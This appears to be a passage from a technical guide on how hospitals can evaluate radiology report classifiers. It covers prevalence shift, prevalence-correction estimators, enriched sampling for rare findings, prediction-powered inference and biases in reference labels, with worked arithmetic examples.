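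If the first comparison gives a high score and the second a low one, the mapping is fine and the classifier needs work or replacement. The hospital should look at each label separately, since a merged score can hide a label that doesn't translate at all. It should also score the results twice, counting uncertain findings first as present and then as absent. If the result changes much, the clinicians have to decide how to count uncertain findings before anyone compares products.

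With a prompted language model, the hospital can put its own definition in the prompt, so the mapping should be exact by design. Comparing the model's labels with the clinicians' labels then shows whether the model follows the definition. The hospital needs two separate sets of reports, one for revising the prompt and one for scoring the final version.

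## Comparing how common each label is in training and local reports

If a finding is rarer at a hospital than in the vendor's data, true cases will make up a smaller share of the reports the classifier flags, even if it recognises the finding equally well in both. This can make the classifier much less useful, so a hospital should compare how common each label is in the vendor's data and in its own reports.

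### How precision depends on prevalence

Let π be the prevalence of a finding, Se the classifier's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The classifier correctly marks Se × π of all reports and wrongly marks (1 − Sp) × (1 − π) of them. Precision is therefore

precision = Se × π / (Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π))

The table applies this to the example hospital's 50,000 reports, for a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

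| Prevalence | Reports with the finding | Correct marks | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 2,000 | 82% | 0.86 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 2,250 | 67% | 0.77 |
| 1% | 500 | 450 | 2,475 | 15% | 0.26 |
| 0.2% | 100 | 90 | 2,495 | 3.5% | 0.07 |

The classifier is the same in every row. In all four cases, most reports don't have the finding, so the number of false alarms barely changes, while the number of correct marks falls a hundredfold. Precision and F1 therefore both fall. A vendor who reports an F1 of 0.86 and a hospital that measures 0.07 could both be right. For half of the marks to be correct at a prevalence of 0.2%, the classifier would need a specificity of 99.8%.

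A classifier with low precision can still be useful. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a reviewer would have to read about seven marked reports a day to catch 90 of the 100 cases a year, which may be worthwhile for free air. But if a researcher used the same marks to select patients for a study, 96.5% of the group wouldn't have the condition.

Large differences in prevalence are common. In the Scottish brain scan study by Casey and colleagues, the prevalence of ischaemic stroke was 37.5% in one group of patients and 15.1% in the other. At these prevalences, the classifier above would have a precision of 92% in the first group and 76% in the second.

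Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect of changes in prevalence on 30 medical image classification tasks. They tested each network on data with equal numbers of every class, then on samples in which the most common class was up to ten times as common as the rarest. F1 differed by as much as 0.46 between the two. Cutoffs tuned on the balanced data were no longer the best for the imbalanced samples. Of 53 papers that had used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibrating the classifier. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) still describes common development workflows as inadequate for changes in prevalence.

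### Three labels that dominate a pooled score

A study by Wei and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, April 2026) shows how the mix of labels can affect a score. They fine-tuned three small language models, then trained them with reinforcement learning, basing 80% of the reward on correct labels and 20% on the required format, which included an explanation. At test time, each model labelled each report five times, and they took the majority label.

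Experts labelled three test sets: 100 reports from Boston, 50 from the NIH and 50 from the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC). Reinforcement learning raised the micro F1 in eight of the nine combinations of model and test set. The largest gain was from 0.64 to 0.73, for Qwen2.5 on the Boston reports. (The paper gives this as 13.2%, which is the relative increase.)

The test sets contain very different mixes of findings. The first six rows show the share of reports with each label.

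| | Training data | Boston test | NIH test | MIDRC test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 17% | 33% | 76% | 98% |
| Pleural effusion | 20% | 31% | 62% | 78% |
| Support devices | 20% | 25% | 68% | 70% |
| Atelectasis | 20% | 27% | 12% | 0% |
| Oedema | 8% | 18% | 6% | 0% |
| Fracture | 3% | 6% | 2% | 0% |
| Share of positive labels from the top three rows | 48% | 48% | 84% | 95% |
| Labels with no positive report, out of 13 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

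A few of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The recall figures for support devices in the Boston test imply 32 positive reports, not 25, which would raise the 48% to 50%. The paper lists cardiomegaly in 1% of the NIH test reports, which would be half a report. These errors don't change the overall result.

Micro recall is the average of the labels' recalls, weighted by how many positive reports each label has. In the MIDRC test, lung opacity, pleural effusion and support devices account for 123 of about 129 positive labels. A model that got those 123 right and missed all the others would have a micro recall of 95% and, with no false alarms, a micro F1 of 0.98. These scores therefore mostly measure performance on three findings. They don't measure recall for fractures or oedema, because no report in the set is positive for either.

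The last row of the next table shows the micro F1, calculated from the label shares, of a program that gives every report those three labels without reading it. The other rows show the models after both stages of training, and GPT-4o with a prompt.

| | Boston | NIH | MIDRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
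| Phi-3 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| The same three labels on every report | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

On the MIDRC reports, this program does better than every other classifier except Llama. GPT-4o found 98% of the positive labels but also added many wrong ones, which lowered its F1. GPT-4o is still the better classifier, because the program would be useless at a hospital where most X-rays are normal.

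A single score per dataset does not show any of this. Readers can work it out here only because Wei and colleagues published the label shares. They also published results for each label on the Boston reports, where Llama's F1 was 0.97 for oedema and 0.60 for lung opacity. Its perfect score for pneumothorax is based on three reports.

### Estimating local prevalence without reference labels

The share of local reports that a classifier marks isn't the prevalence, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. If the hospital knows the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct for both. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The marked share q is

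q = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

and solving for the prevalence gives

π = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

If a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity marks 13.5% of reports, the estimated prevalence is (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 10%. The formula fails if sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, because the classifier is then equally likely to mark reports with and without the finding. It can also give a prevalence below 0% or above 100%, which means that the sensitivity or specificity is wrong for these reports or that the sample is too small.

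A classifier that assigns each report exactly one of several labels can also confuse one label with another. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a correction for this, called black box shift estimation. It uses a confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true label.

Suppose a classifier sorts reports into pneumothorax, free air and neither, and a, b and c are the unknown true shares. If its error rates are the same as on the developer's data, the shares it marks are:

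- marked as pneumothorax = 0.90a + 0.20b + 0.01c
- marked as free air = 0.05a + 0.70b + 0.005c
- marked as neither = 0.05a + 0.10b + 0.985c

The 0.20 means the classifier labels a fifth of free-air reports as pneumothorax. If it labels 4.75% of local reports as pneumothorax, 1.375% as free air and the rest as neither, the only solution is a = 4%, b = 1% and c = 95%. The method works even if the classifier is inaccurate or badly calibrated, as long as the equations have a single solution.

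Most report classifiers can give a report several labels, so these equations don't apply directly. With 14 labels, there are 16,384 possible combinations, far too many for a confusion matrix. The practical alternative is to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction to each label separately.

If a classifier outputs probabilities, a third method is available. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, proposed estimating the prevalence with expectation maximisation (EM), a procedure that alternates between two steps. It starts from the training prevalence. In the first step, it adjusts each report's probability to the current estimate of local prevalence. For a single label, if p is the classifier's probability, π the training prevalence and π′ the current estimate, the adjusted probability p′ satisfies

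p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

In the second step, the average of the adjusted probabilities becomes the new estimate, and the two steps repeat until it stops changing.

Suppose half of the training reports had the finding. On 1,000 local reports, the classifier gives 260 a probability of 0.9 and 740 a probability of 0.1. The average is 31%, but those probabilities are based on the training prevalence of 50%. Adjusting them to a prevalence of 31% turns 0.9 into 0.80 and 0.1 into 0.05, and the average falls to 24%. Repeating the adjustment with each new average gives 22%, then 21%, and the estimate settles at 20%.

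Saerens and colleagues compared EM with the confusion matrix method on artificial data, using networks trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix method 18.1%. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, EM estimated between 18.0% and 24.8%, and the confusion matrix method between 21.5% and 31.3%. The researchers had measured the confusion matrix on the networks' training data, where networks usually make fewer errors, which probably explains part of that method's larger error. A hospital should use only error rates measured on reports that the developer kept out of training.

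*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) lists both approaches as the state of the art among methods that work on a finished classifier's output, but warns that EM needs a fully calibrated classifier to reach the right answer. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one number, isn't enough. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that it leaves the average prediction systematically different from the true class shares, even on data like that used for calibration. Adding a separate constant to each class's score can correct this.

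EM is a poor choice for prompted language models because it needs calibrated probabilities, which Wei and colleagues note are still hard to get from these models. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs only yes-or-no answers from the model.

### Adjusting probabilities and cutoffs

Once the hospital has estimated local prevalence, it can use the same formula to adjust the classifier's probabilities. Suppose a label's prevalence was 20% in training but is 1% locally. The formula multiplies the odds by 0.04, so a probability of 0.8 becomes 0.14. To mark only reports that are more likely than not to have the finding, the hospital can apply a cutoff of 0.5 to the adjusted probabilities or, equivalently, 0.96 to the original ones.

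A cutoff of 0.5 treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed case is k times as bad, the best cutoff for the adjusted probability is 1 / (1 + k). For k = 50 that is about 0.02, or 0.33 before adjustment. In this example, the relative harm of the two errors affects the cutoff as much as the prevalence does.

Godau and colleagues recommend judging a classifier by its expected cost at the local prevalence instead of by F1. Counting a false alarm as 1 and a missed case as k, the expected cost per report is

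k × π × (1 − Se) + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp)

At a prevalence of 0.2%, the example hospital's classifier misses 10 of the 100 cases a year and raises 2,495 false alarms. Without a classifier, the hospital would miss all 100. The classifier therefore raises about 28 false alarms for each extra case it catches, and is worth using if a missed case is at least 28 times as bad as a false alarm. A missed case of free air surely is, though a phrase search may do the same job more cheaply.

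In one set of image tasks, recalibrating the networks to the new prevalence lowered the expected cost by 25% on average. An estimated prevalence may be good enough for this. In a simulation in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), recalibrating with estimated prevalences gave almost the same results as recalibrating with the true ones.

Adjusting for prevalence when it hasn't changed can slightly lower accuracy, from 87.0% to 86.9% in the artificial data of Saerens and colleagues. They suggest first testing whether the new prevalence fits the data significantly better than the old one.

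A prompted language model that only outputs a list of findings has no cutoff to adjust. The hospital can change the prompt's instructions for doubtful mentions, but that changes the model's sensitivity and specificity, so the hospital has to measure them again.

### Checking that each finding is described alike

All of these methods assume that only the prevalence has changed. Reports with a finding must describe it in the same mix of ways at both sites, and reports without it must also be similar across the two sites. Otherwise the developer's sensitivity and specificity, and the corrections based on them, don't apply locally.

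The results of Wei and colleagues allow a rough check. If Llama's recall for each label had been the same at every site as in Boston, its micro recall would have been about 67% on the MIDRC reports and 70% on the NIH reports. It was actually 98% and 86%. Most of the gap comes from lung opacity. Llama found it in only 15 of the 33 Boston reports that had it, but must have found nearly all the cases in the MIDRC reports to reach 98% overall.

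The Boston readers may have counted findings such as atelectasis as lung opacity, while the model listed them only under their own names. A prevalence estimate for MIDRC based on the Boston recall would have been far too high. If Llama marked 98% of the MIDRC reports, dividing by a recall of 45% would give a prevalence of over 200%. That result is obviously impossible, but at a hospital where lung opacity is less common, the same error could produce a believable figure.

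A hospital can't test the assumption from the number of marked reports alone, because some prevalence between 0% and 100% will usually fit it. Probabilities make a test possible. Suppose the developer's classifier gave scores in these ranges:

| Score | Reports with the finding | Reports without it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 90% |
| Middle | 15% | 9% |
| High | 80% | 1% |

If only the prevalence has changed, between 9% and 15% of local reports will have a middle score, whatever the new prevalence is. If 25% do, something else has changed too. For example, local radiologists may use ambiguous wording that the classifier gives a middle score.

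*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a fuller version of this test for images. The test compares new images with a reference set, using both the classifier's outputs and numerical descriptions of the images from a separate network. If the two sets differ, the test estimates the new prevalence, resamples the reference set to match it and compares the image descriptions again. If they no longer differ, the test attributes the original difference to prevalence alone.

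With 1,000 new images, the program correctly identified changes in prevalence 95% of the time, and changes in both prevalence and image characteristics 85% of the time. Comparing only the classifier's outputs detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the proportion of men and women in chest X-rays. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for prevalence when something else has changed can badly damage calibration.

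The same approach should work on reports if a language model supplies the numerical descriptions, but a hospital would have to check this. Even if it does work, it won't help much with rare labels. If a finding is present in 0.2% of reports, a reference set of 2,000 contains about four examples, so even a complete change in how radiologists describe that finding would barely affect the comparison.

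A new condition breaks the assumption outright. Lipton and colleagues require every label that occurs locally to occur in the training data as well. Their introductory example is a pneumonia classifier that marked 0.1% of patients as positive in one season and 5% a few months later. Their correction treats such a jump as an outbreak of the same pneumonia. If the cause were a new lung disease that resembles pneumonia, the share of patients marked positive could rise just as much, and the correction would report a pneumonia outbreak that didn't happen.

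If the hospital defines a label differently from the developer, the correction estimates prevalence under the developer's definition. For example, if the developer counts healed fractures and the hospital wants only new ones, the estimate will be too high even after correction. The hospital therefore has to finish its mapping table before it estimates prevalence.

Other findings in the same reports can also change the error rates. Suppose a classifier for pneumothorax has a specificity of 99% for reports without a chest tube but only 80% for reports with one, because radiologists often mention the tube and the treated pneumothorax together. At the developer's hospital, 5% of the reports without a pneumothorax mention a tube, so the overall specificity is 98%. At a hospital with more intensive care, 25% of these reports mention a tube, so the specificity is 94%. If the true prevalence there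 is 2% and sensitivity is 90%, the Rogan–Gladen correction with the developer's specificity gives an estimated prevalence of 6.2%. Correcting separately for reports with and without a tube would solve this if the developer measured specificity for each group.

### Why the estimates are unstable for rare labels

Even when the assumption holds, a small error in the specificity estimate can badly distort the estimated prevalence of a rare label. Suppose free air has a true prevalence of 0.2% and the hospital believes the classifier's specificity is 95%. If the true specificity is 94%, the correction gives a prevalence of 1.4%, seven times the true value. If it is 96%, the correction gives −1.0%.

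Edwards and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. If n is the number of local reports, and the developer measured sensitivity on m reports with the finding and specificity on r reports without it, the variance of the estimate is

[q(1 − q)/n + Se(1 − Se)π²/m + Sp(1 − Sp)(1 − π)²/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

With n = 50,000, m = 100 and r = 1,000, the 95% margin is about 1.6 percentage points whether the prevalence is 10% or 0.2%. That is narrow enough for an estimate of 10% to be useful, but too wide for an estimate of 0.2%. Even if the hospital knew the error rates exactly, a full year of reports would leave a margin of 0.23 points, which is still larger than the 0.2% prevalence. These margins are only rough. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that intervals of this kind perform poorly.

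The worked example in Edwards and colleagues has the same weakness. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 points, mostly because the specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV.

The method of Lipton and colleagues has the same problem. They prove a limit on its error, but if the rarest label has a prevalence of 0.2%, the proof applies only with about 400 million labelled reports, even for a perfect classifier. The limit is very conservative, so the method can work with far fewer reports, but the hospital would then have no guarantee about its error.

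For a rare label, counting confirmed cases is a better way to measure prevalence than correcting an estimate. The example hospital already sends every report that mentions free air to a reviewer, and the number of cases the reviewer confirms in a year gives a minimum for the prevalence.

### What developers should publish

A hospital can make these comparisons only if the developer publishes enough about the data. For every dataset used in training, tuning or testing, the developer should provide a table with one row per label. Here is an invented example for a test set of 2,000 reports.

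| Label | Present | Uncertain | Ruled out | Not mentioned | Section read | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 400 | 60 | 900 | 640 | full report | two radiologists |
| Pneumothorax | 80 | 20 | 1,300 | 600 | full report | two radiologists |
| Free air | 4 | 1 | 35 | 1,960 | impression | language model |

Counts are better than percentages because they show that the free-air result depends on four reports. The status columns matter because sites differ in how often radiologists hedge. In the data of Yu and colleagues, the share of uncertain findings was about twice as high in the NIH reports as in the Boston ones. Testing whether a classifier reads "no free air" correctly also requires reports that rule the finding out, and there are few of these for a label that is almost never mentioned.

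The last two columns can explain differences that look like differences between patients. Wei and colleagues drew two random samples from the Boston collection. GPT-4o labelled 1,000 reports and found cardiomegaly in 20% and oedema in 9%. A radiologist and another expert labelled 100 and found cardiomegaly in 35% and oedema in 18%. Gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance, so the labelling probably differed. The reports the experts labelled were also longer, averaging 60 words against 48, so the two samples may not have contained the same sections.

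The developer should also state how it chose the reports. The 687 hand-labelled Boston reports were chosen to include extra cases of less common findings, so their label shares don't reflect the hospital's patients. Counts of the findings that often appear together, such as pneumothorax and chest tubes, would let a hospital check for the kind of error described above.

Finally, each test set needs counts of correct marks, false alarms and missed cases for every label. A hospital can use these to calculate sensitivity and specificity, then use its own prevalence to estimate the precision it would get. A published F1 isn't enough for this, because many combinations of sensitivity and specificity give the same F1 but lead to very different precision at another hospital.

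## Building a local test set that contains enough rare cases

To measure recall on a rare condition, a hospital needs reports that state the condition, and a random sample contains very few of them. The hospital can find more by searching, but a search finds some kinds of cases more easily than others, so it has to correct for how it chose the reports.

### Why a random sample falls short

Suppose the example hospital wants 60 positive reports for the condition present in 0.2% of its reports. Its readers would have to read about 30,000 random reports to find them. At a minute per report, that takes 500 hours if one person reads each report and 1,000 hours in total if two do.

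Even a classifier that finds all 60 cases might have a miss rate of almost one in 20. If its miss rate is m, the probability that it finds all 60 is (1 − m)^60, which is below 5% only if m is above 4.9%. The *rule of three* is a shortcut for this calculation. It puts the 95% upper limit on the miss rate at about 3/n after n cases without a miss.

| Positive reports, all found | Miss rate still possible | Random reports needed at 0.2% |
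|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 5,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 15,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 150,000 |

The hospital needs more cases if the classifier does miss some. To estimate a recall of r to within ±d, it needs about 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d² positive reports. For a recall of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 138 positive reports. Finding that many would take about 69,000 randomly chosen reports, which is more than the hospital produces in a year. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same difficulty for programs that look for flaws in tests of AI agents, because only labelled positives help to estimate recall and they are hard to collect when flaws are rare.

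A random sample of ordinary size can contain too few cases of a rare label to test a classifier on it. For *BRAX, Brazilian labeled chest x-ray dataset*, Reis, de Paiva and colleagues (2022) adapted the CheXpert labeler to Portuguese, and two radiologists checked its output on 1,000 random reports. The results table has no score for ruled-out pneumonia, possible consolidation and six other combinations of label and status, presumably because the sample had no such cases. Pneumothorax has a perfect score throughout, but only 0.52% of the images in the dataset carry that label, so the sample probably contained about five positive reports. With five out of five correct, the 95% interval for recall extends down to 57%.

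Several reports on one patient also provide less information than the same number on different patients. Someone with free air after an operation may have an X-ray every day, and the radiologist may copy most of the text from the day before. If 60 positive reports come from 25 patients, the hospital may learn little more from them than from 25 reports, one per patient. The simplest solution is to keep only one report for each patient.

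### Searching for cases and correcting for the search

In *enriched sampling*, the hospital includes more reports that are likely to be positive. Suppose a keyword search of one year's 50,000 reports selects 1,000, and readers find 80 cases among them. If the classifier flags 72 of those 80, its recall on them is 90%.

That figure is too high if the search missed some cases and the classifier does worse on those. This is quite likely, because both the search and the classifier may miss a report with the phrase "lucency beneath the diaphragm" instead of "free air". To check, the readers also label a random 5% (2,450) of the other 49,000 reports. They find one case, which the classifier missed. Since they read one in 20 of these reports, that case represents about 20. The classifier therefore found 72 of about 100 cases, a recall of about 72%.

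The general formula gives each labelled report i a weight w_i, which is 1 divided by the probability that the hospital selected it:

recall = Σ w_i y_i c_i / Σ w_i y_i

Here y_i is 1 if report i has the condition, c_i is 1 if the classifier marks it, and each is otherwise 0. The keyword reports have a weight of 1 because the readers labelled all of them, and the reports in the random sample have a weight of 20. The recall is (72 × 1 + 0 × 20) / (80 × 1 + 1 × 20), or 72%. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) uses a formula of the same form to estimate an image classifier's sensitivity in a different mix of patients.

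Weighting works only if every report had some chance of selection. If the readers label only the keyword results, no formula can recover the cases that the keywords missed. The same is true if the hospital labels only the reports that the classifier marks. This measures precision well, but recall would come out as 100%.

The estimate of 72% is very uncertain because it depends heavily on one report. Finding one case in a 5% sample is compatible with 1 to about 110 cases among the 49,000 reports. If the classifier misses all of them, its recall is between 38% and 89%. If there are 20 such cases, the sample has a 36% chance of containing none, and the hospital would then report a recall of 90%. An empty sample is also weak evidence that the search missed nothing, since there could still be almost 60 cases in the unread reports.

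A second search by a different method can reduce this problem. Suppose a language model reads the 49,000 reports and flags 500, which contain 18 of the 20 remaining cases. The readers label all 500, and the classifier finds 6 of the 18 cases. This brings the known cases to 98, of which the classifier found 78, or 80%. Because only two cases are still missing, this estimate is likely to be much closer to the truth.

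But the hospital can't prove that only two are left. To show with 95% confidence that there are fewer than about 10, its readers would need to label a quarter of the remaining reports, roughly 12,600, and find no cases. In practice, the hospital will have to rely partly on the two searches being different, because searches that use the same list of synonyms will miss the same reports.

In this approach, called *stratified sampling*, the hospital divides the reports into groups (strata) and samples each at its own rate. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends it for measuring how many rule-breaking comments a website's moderation misses. Dividing the comments poorly makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people still label a random sample from every group. In a simulation in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business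 Liaisons* (2025), sampling 60 items from each of 10 groups reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. Other methods adjust each item's chance of selection separately. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) bases this chance on the classifier's probabilities, but notes that few methods are designed for very rare categories and a very small labelling budget.

The hospital can also search older reports. If one year yields 80 cases, five years might yield 400. Radiologists and templates change, though, so it is worth calculating recall for the most recent year separately.

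### Combining expert labels with machine labels

Readers might label a few thousand reports, while a language model can label all 50,000. *Prediction-powered inference* uses both. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate the machine's average error from the reports that have both kinds of label, and correct the machine's result for the rest. To estimate an average, such as the share of reports with a pleural effusion, the formula is

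estimate = λ × (average machine label on the other reports) + average of (expert label − λ × machine label) on the expert-labelled reports

Suppose experts find an effusion in 12% of 1,000 randomly chosen reports, while the machine marks one in 14% of the same reports and in 13% of the other 49,000. With λ = 1, the estimated prevalence is 13% + (12% − 14%), or 11%. If the experts and the machine disagree on 40 of the 1,000 reports, the 95% margin of error is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.0 using the expert labels alone.

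The number λ sets the weight given to the machine labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine labels are biased. *PPI++* (2023) adds a way to choose λ automatically, so that poor machine labels get little weight.

Recall needs a different formula, because it is an average over only the positive reports. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, derive one:

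recall = R_expert + ω × (R_machine, all reports − R_machine, expert-labelled reports)

R_expert is recall measured against the expert labels. The other two terms are recall measured against the machine labels, as if those were correct, and ω plays a similar role to λ. Suppose recall is 90% against the expert labels, and against the machine labels it is 86% on the same reports and 80% on the full year's reports. The expert-labelled reports were apparently easier than average, so with ω = 0.8 the estimate falls to 85%.

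The machine labels must come from a program other than the classifier under test. A classifier always has 100% recall against its own labels, so the correction would be zero.

Zou and colleagues also give a version for samples in which some reports were more likely to be labelled than others. It uses the same weights as the enriched sample, so the two methods can be combined. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many expert labels a study needs, based on the machine's sensitivity and specificity.

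The method has limited value for very rare labels. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) warn in *Demystifying Prediction-Powered Inference* that when there are few expert labels, only highly accurate machine labels improve the estimate, and random ones can make it worse. The intervals of Zou and colleagues are also large-sample approximations, so they don't suit an estimate that rests on a single case with a weight of 20. If the machine misses the same oddly worded reports as the keyword search, its labels add almost no information about them.

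Song and colleagues list three assumptions behind the original method. The expert-labelled reports must be representative of the rest, the model must not have learned from any of the reports used in the estimate, and its input must be available for every report. They show on housing data that breaking the second assumption makes the intervals too narrow. A hospital would make the same mistake if it used its expert-labelled reports to revise a language model's prompt and then used the same reports to correct that model's labels.

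### Who supplies the reference labels

Annotators should label the report text, because image labels can't test whether a classifier read a report correctly, as the comparison of tools on Scottish brain scans showed. In *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019), one group of radiologists labeled 1,000 chest X-rays and another labeled the reports. The image readers found an enlarged heart in 121 studies and the report readers in 37, but both groups found one in only about 13 of the same studies. Most disagreements arose because the reporting radiologists had left out findings that didn't matter for the patient's immediate care.

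*Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, the July 2026 study in which radiologists found fewer effusions from reports than from images, also measures how much the choice between the two affects test results. The same two radiologists labelled its 650 Cambridge studies from both reports and images, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. The table shows agreement (kappa) for the findings with the highest and lowest values, and for consolidation.

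| Finding | Between image readers | Between report readers | Image labels against report labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.15 | 0.80 or higher | – |
| Pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.80 or higher | 0.55 |
| Consolidation | – | 0.94 | 0.22 |

For consolidation, the two report readers agreed almost perfectly with each other, but their labels had little in common with the image labels. High agreement therefore shows that readers label consistently, but they may not be labelling what the hospital wants to measure. Across 12 findings, 59% of the positive image labels were negative in the reports, and 40% of the positive report labels were negative in the image labels.

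The choice of labels also changed which image classifier ranked first. For atelectasis, the classifier that ranked first on the report labels ranked ninth on the image labels. For consolidation, the one that ranked first on the image labels ranked thirteenth on the report labels. The study tested only image classifiers, and its main analysis excluded findings with fewer than 50 positive cases, so it doesn't show how large these effects are for report classifiers or rare conditions.

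Labels also depend on which section of the report is read. When the same radiologists labelled the findings and impression sections of 735 Boston studies separately, the average kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.31, and for atelectasis it was 0.20. Neither set is wrong, because impressions often interpret or leave out what the findings section describes.

For an alert about a dangerous condition, the readers should label the whole report and record which section mentions it. Suppose 10 of the hospital's 80 known cases appear only in the findings section. A classifier that reads only the impression then can't have a recall above 88% on the 80 cases. The hospital could fix that by giving the classifier more text, but it would not discover the problem from a test set based on impressions alone.

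The test set should also store the exact text that the readers labelled. The Cambridge researchers did not reuse the standard expert labels for the Boston reports because those labels were made for an earlier version of the dataset, and the released text doesn't always match that version.

### How readers and machines bias the labels

Readers who correct a program's labels, as the residents did for *RadPRISM*, may overlook what the program left out. The radiologists who checked BRAX also worked this way, as did the medical student in *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development* (Kreutzer, Caselitz and colleagues, 2025), who corrected GPT-4o's labels for German arm and hand X-ray reports under a radiologist's supervision. GPT-4o got 98.6% of the labels right, but it got every label right in only 71% to 86% of reports, depending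 on the body part and hospital.

Kreutzer and colleagues allowed no uncertain labels in their test set and used later scans to decide whether each doubtful finding was really there. That makes sense for testing an image classifier, but a hospital testing a report classifier should keep "uncertain" as a reference label. Otherwise, a classifier that correctly reads "possible fracture" as uncertain would be marked wrong.

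Leaving out difficult cases causes a different bias. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (Wei, Flanders and colleagues, 2026), language models suggested labels from the reports of 13,735 chest X-ray studies. The researchers then picked 1,000 studies that covered all 12 labels, and three radiologists compared each image with its suggested labels. A study could enter the final set of 200 only if at least two radiologists fully agreed with the suggestions, which ruled out 62% of the 1,000.

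This rule gives a clean set of images, but it would invalidate a test of a report classifier because it removes many of the reports that a language model got wrong. Even though the selection favored less common findings, hiatal hernia and lymphadenopathy appeared in fewer than ten cases.

At the example hospital, two people should read each report without seeing the classifier's output or each other's labels, and a third should settle disagreements. The disputed reports stay in the test set. If the readers disputed 4 of the 8 cases that the classifier missed, dropping those 4 would raise its recall from 72 of 80 (90%) to 72 of 76 (95%), so it is better to publish recall both with and without the disputed reports.

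A hospital might skip the readers and use a language model's labels as the reference. Chavoshi and colleagues, whose simulation of a perfect image AI appeared earlier, tested the effect of such labels at several prevalences. The next table uses the same arithmetic for a perfect classifier scored against a language model that finds every true case but also marks some negative reports as positive. The 0.2% row extends the calculation to the example hospital.

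| Prevalence | Language model's specificity 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| 10% | 53% | 69% | 92% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 4% | 17% |

If a language model with a specificity of 99% labels 50,000 test reports at a prevalence of 0.2%, it marks about 500 as positive wrongly and 100 correctly, so a perfect classifier scored against those labels appears to miss five cases in six. At high prevalence, labeling errors mainly lower the classifier's apparent specificity. If 90% of patients have the condition and the language model misses a tenth of them, a perfect classifier appears to have a specificity of 53%.

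Chavoshi and colleagues also simulated a classifier with a true sensitivity of 95% at a prevalence of 10%. When the language model's specificity was below 95%, all 5,000 runs underestimated the classifier's sensitivity. Raising the language model's specificity from 90% to 100% reduced the uncertainty about the classifier's sensitivity by up to 24 percentage points, whereas the same improvement in the language model's sensitivity reduced it by up to 6 points.

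These runs assumed that the classifier and the language model make their errors independently. If they tend to make the same errors, the classifier's score rises instead. In one of the study's examples, a classifier with a true specificity of 80% could appear to have a specificity of 95%. This is a real risk if both are built on similar language models. Language models are therefore useful for finding likely cases, but people should decide which are real.

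### Testing with written and altered reports

The hospital can also write its own test reports. These can include wordings that may not appear in its archive for years, and the hospital knows the correct label for each report. A short set for free air might look like this.

| Sentence | What it tests | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumoperitoneum is present. | synonym | present |
| Lucency beneath the right hemidiaphragm, outside the bowel. | description without the name | present |
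| Free air is not seen. | negation after the finding | absent |
| The free air seen on Monday has resolved. | history | absent |
| Cannot exclude free air. | uncertainty | uncertain |
| Colon lies above the liver, mimicking free air. | harmless lookalike | absent |

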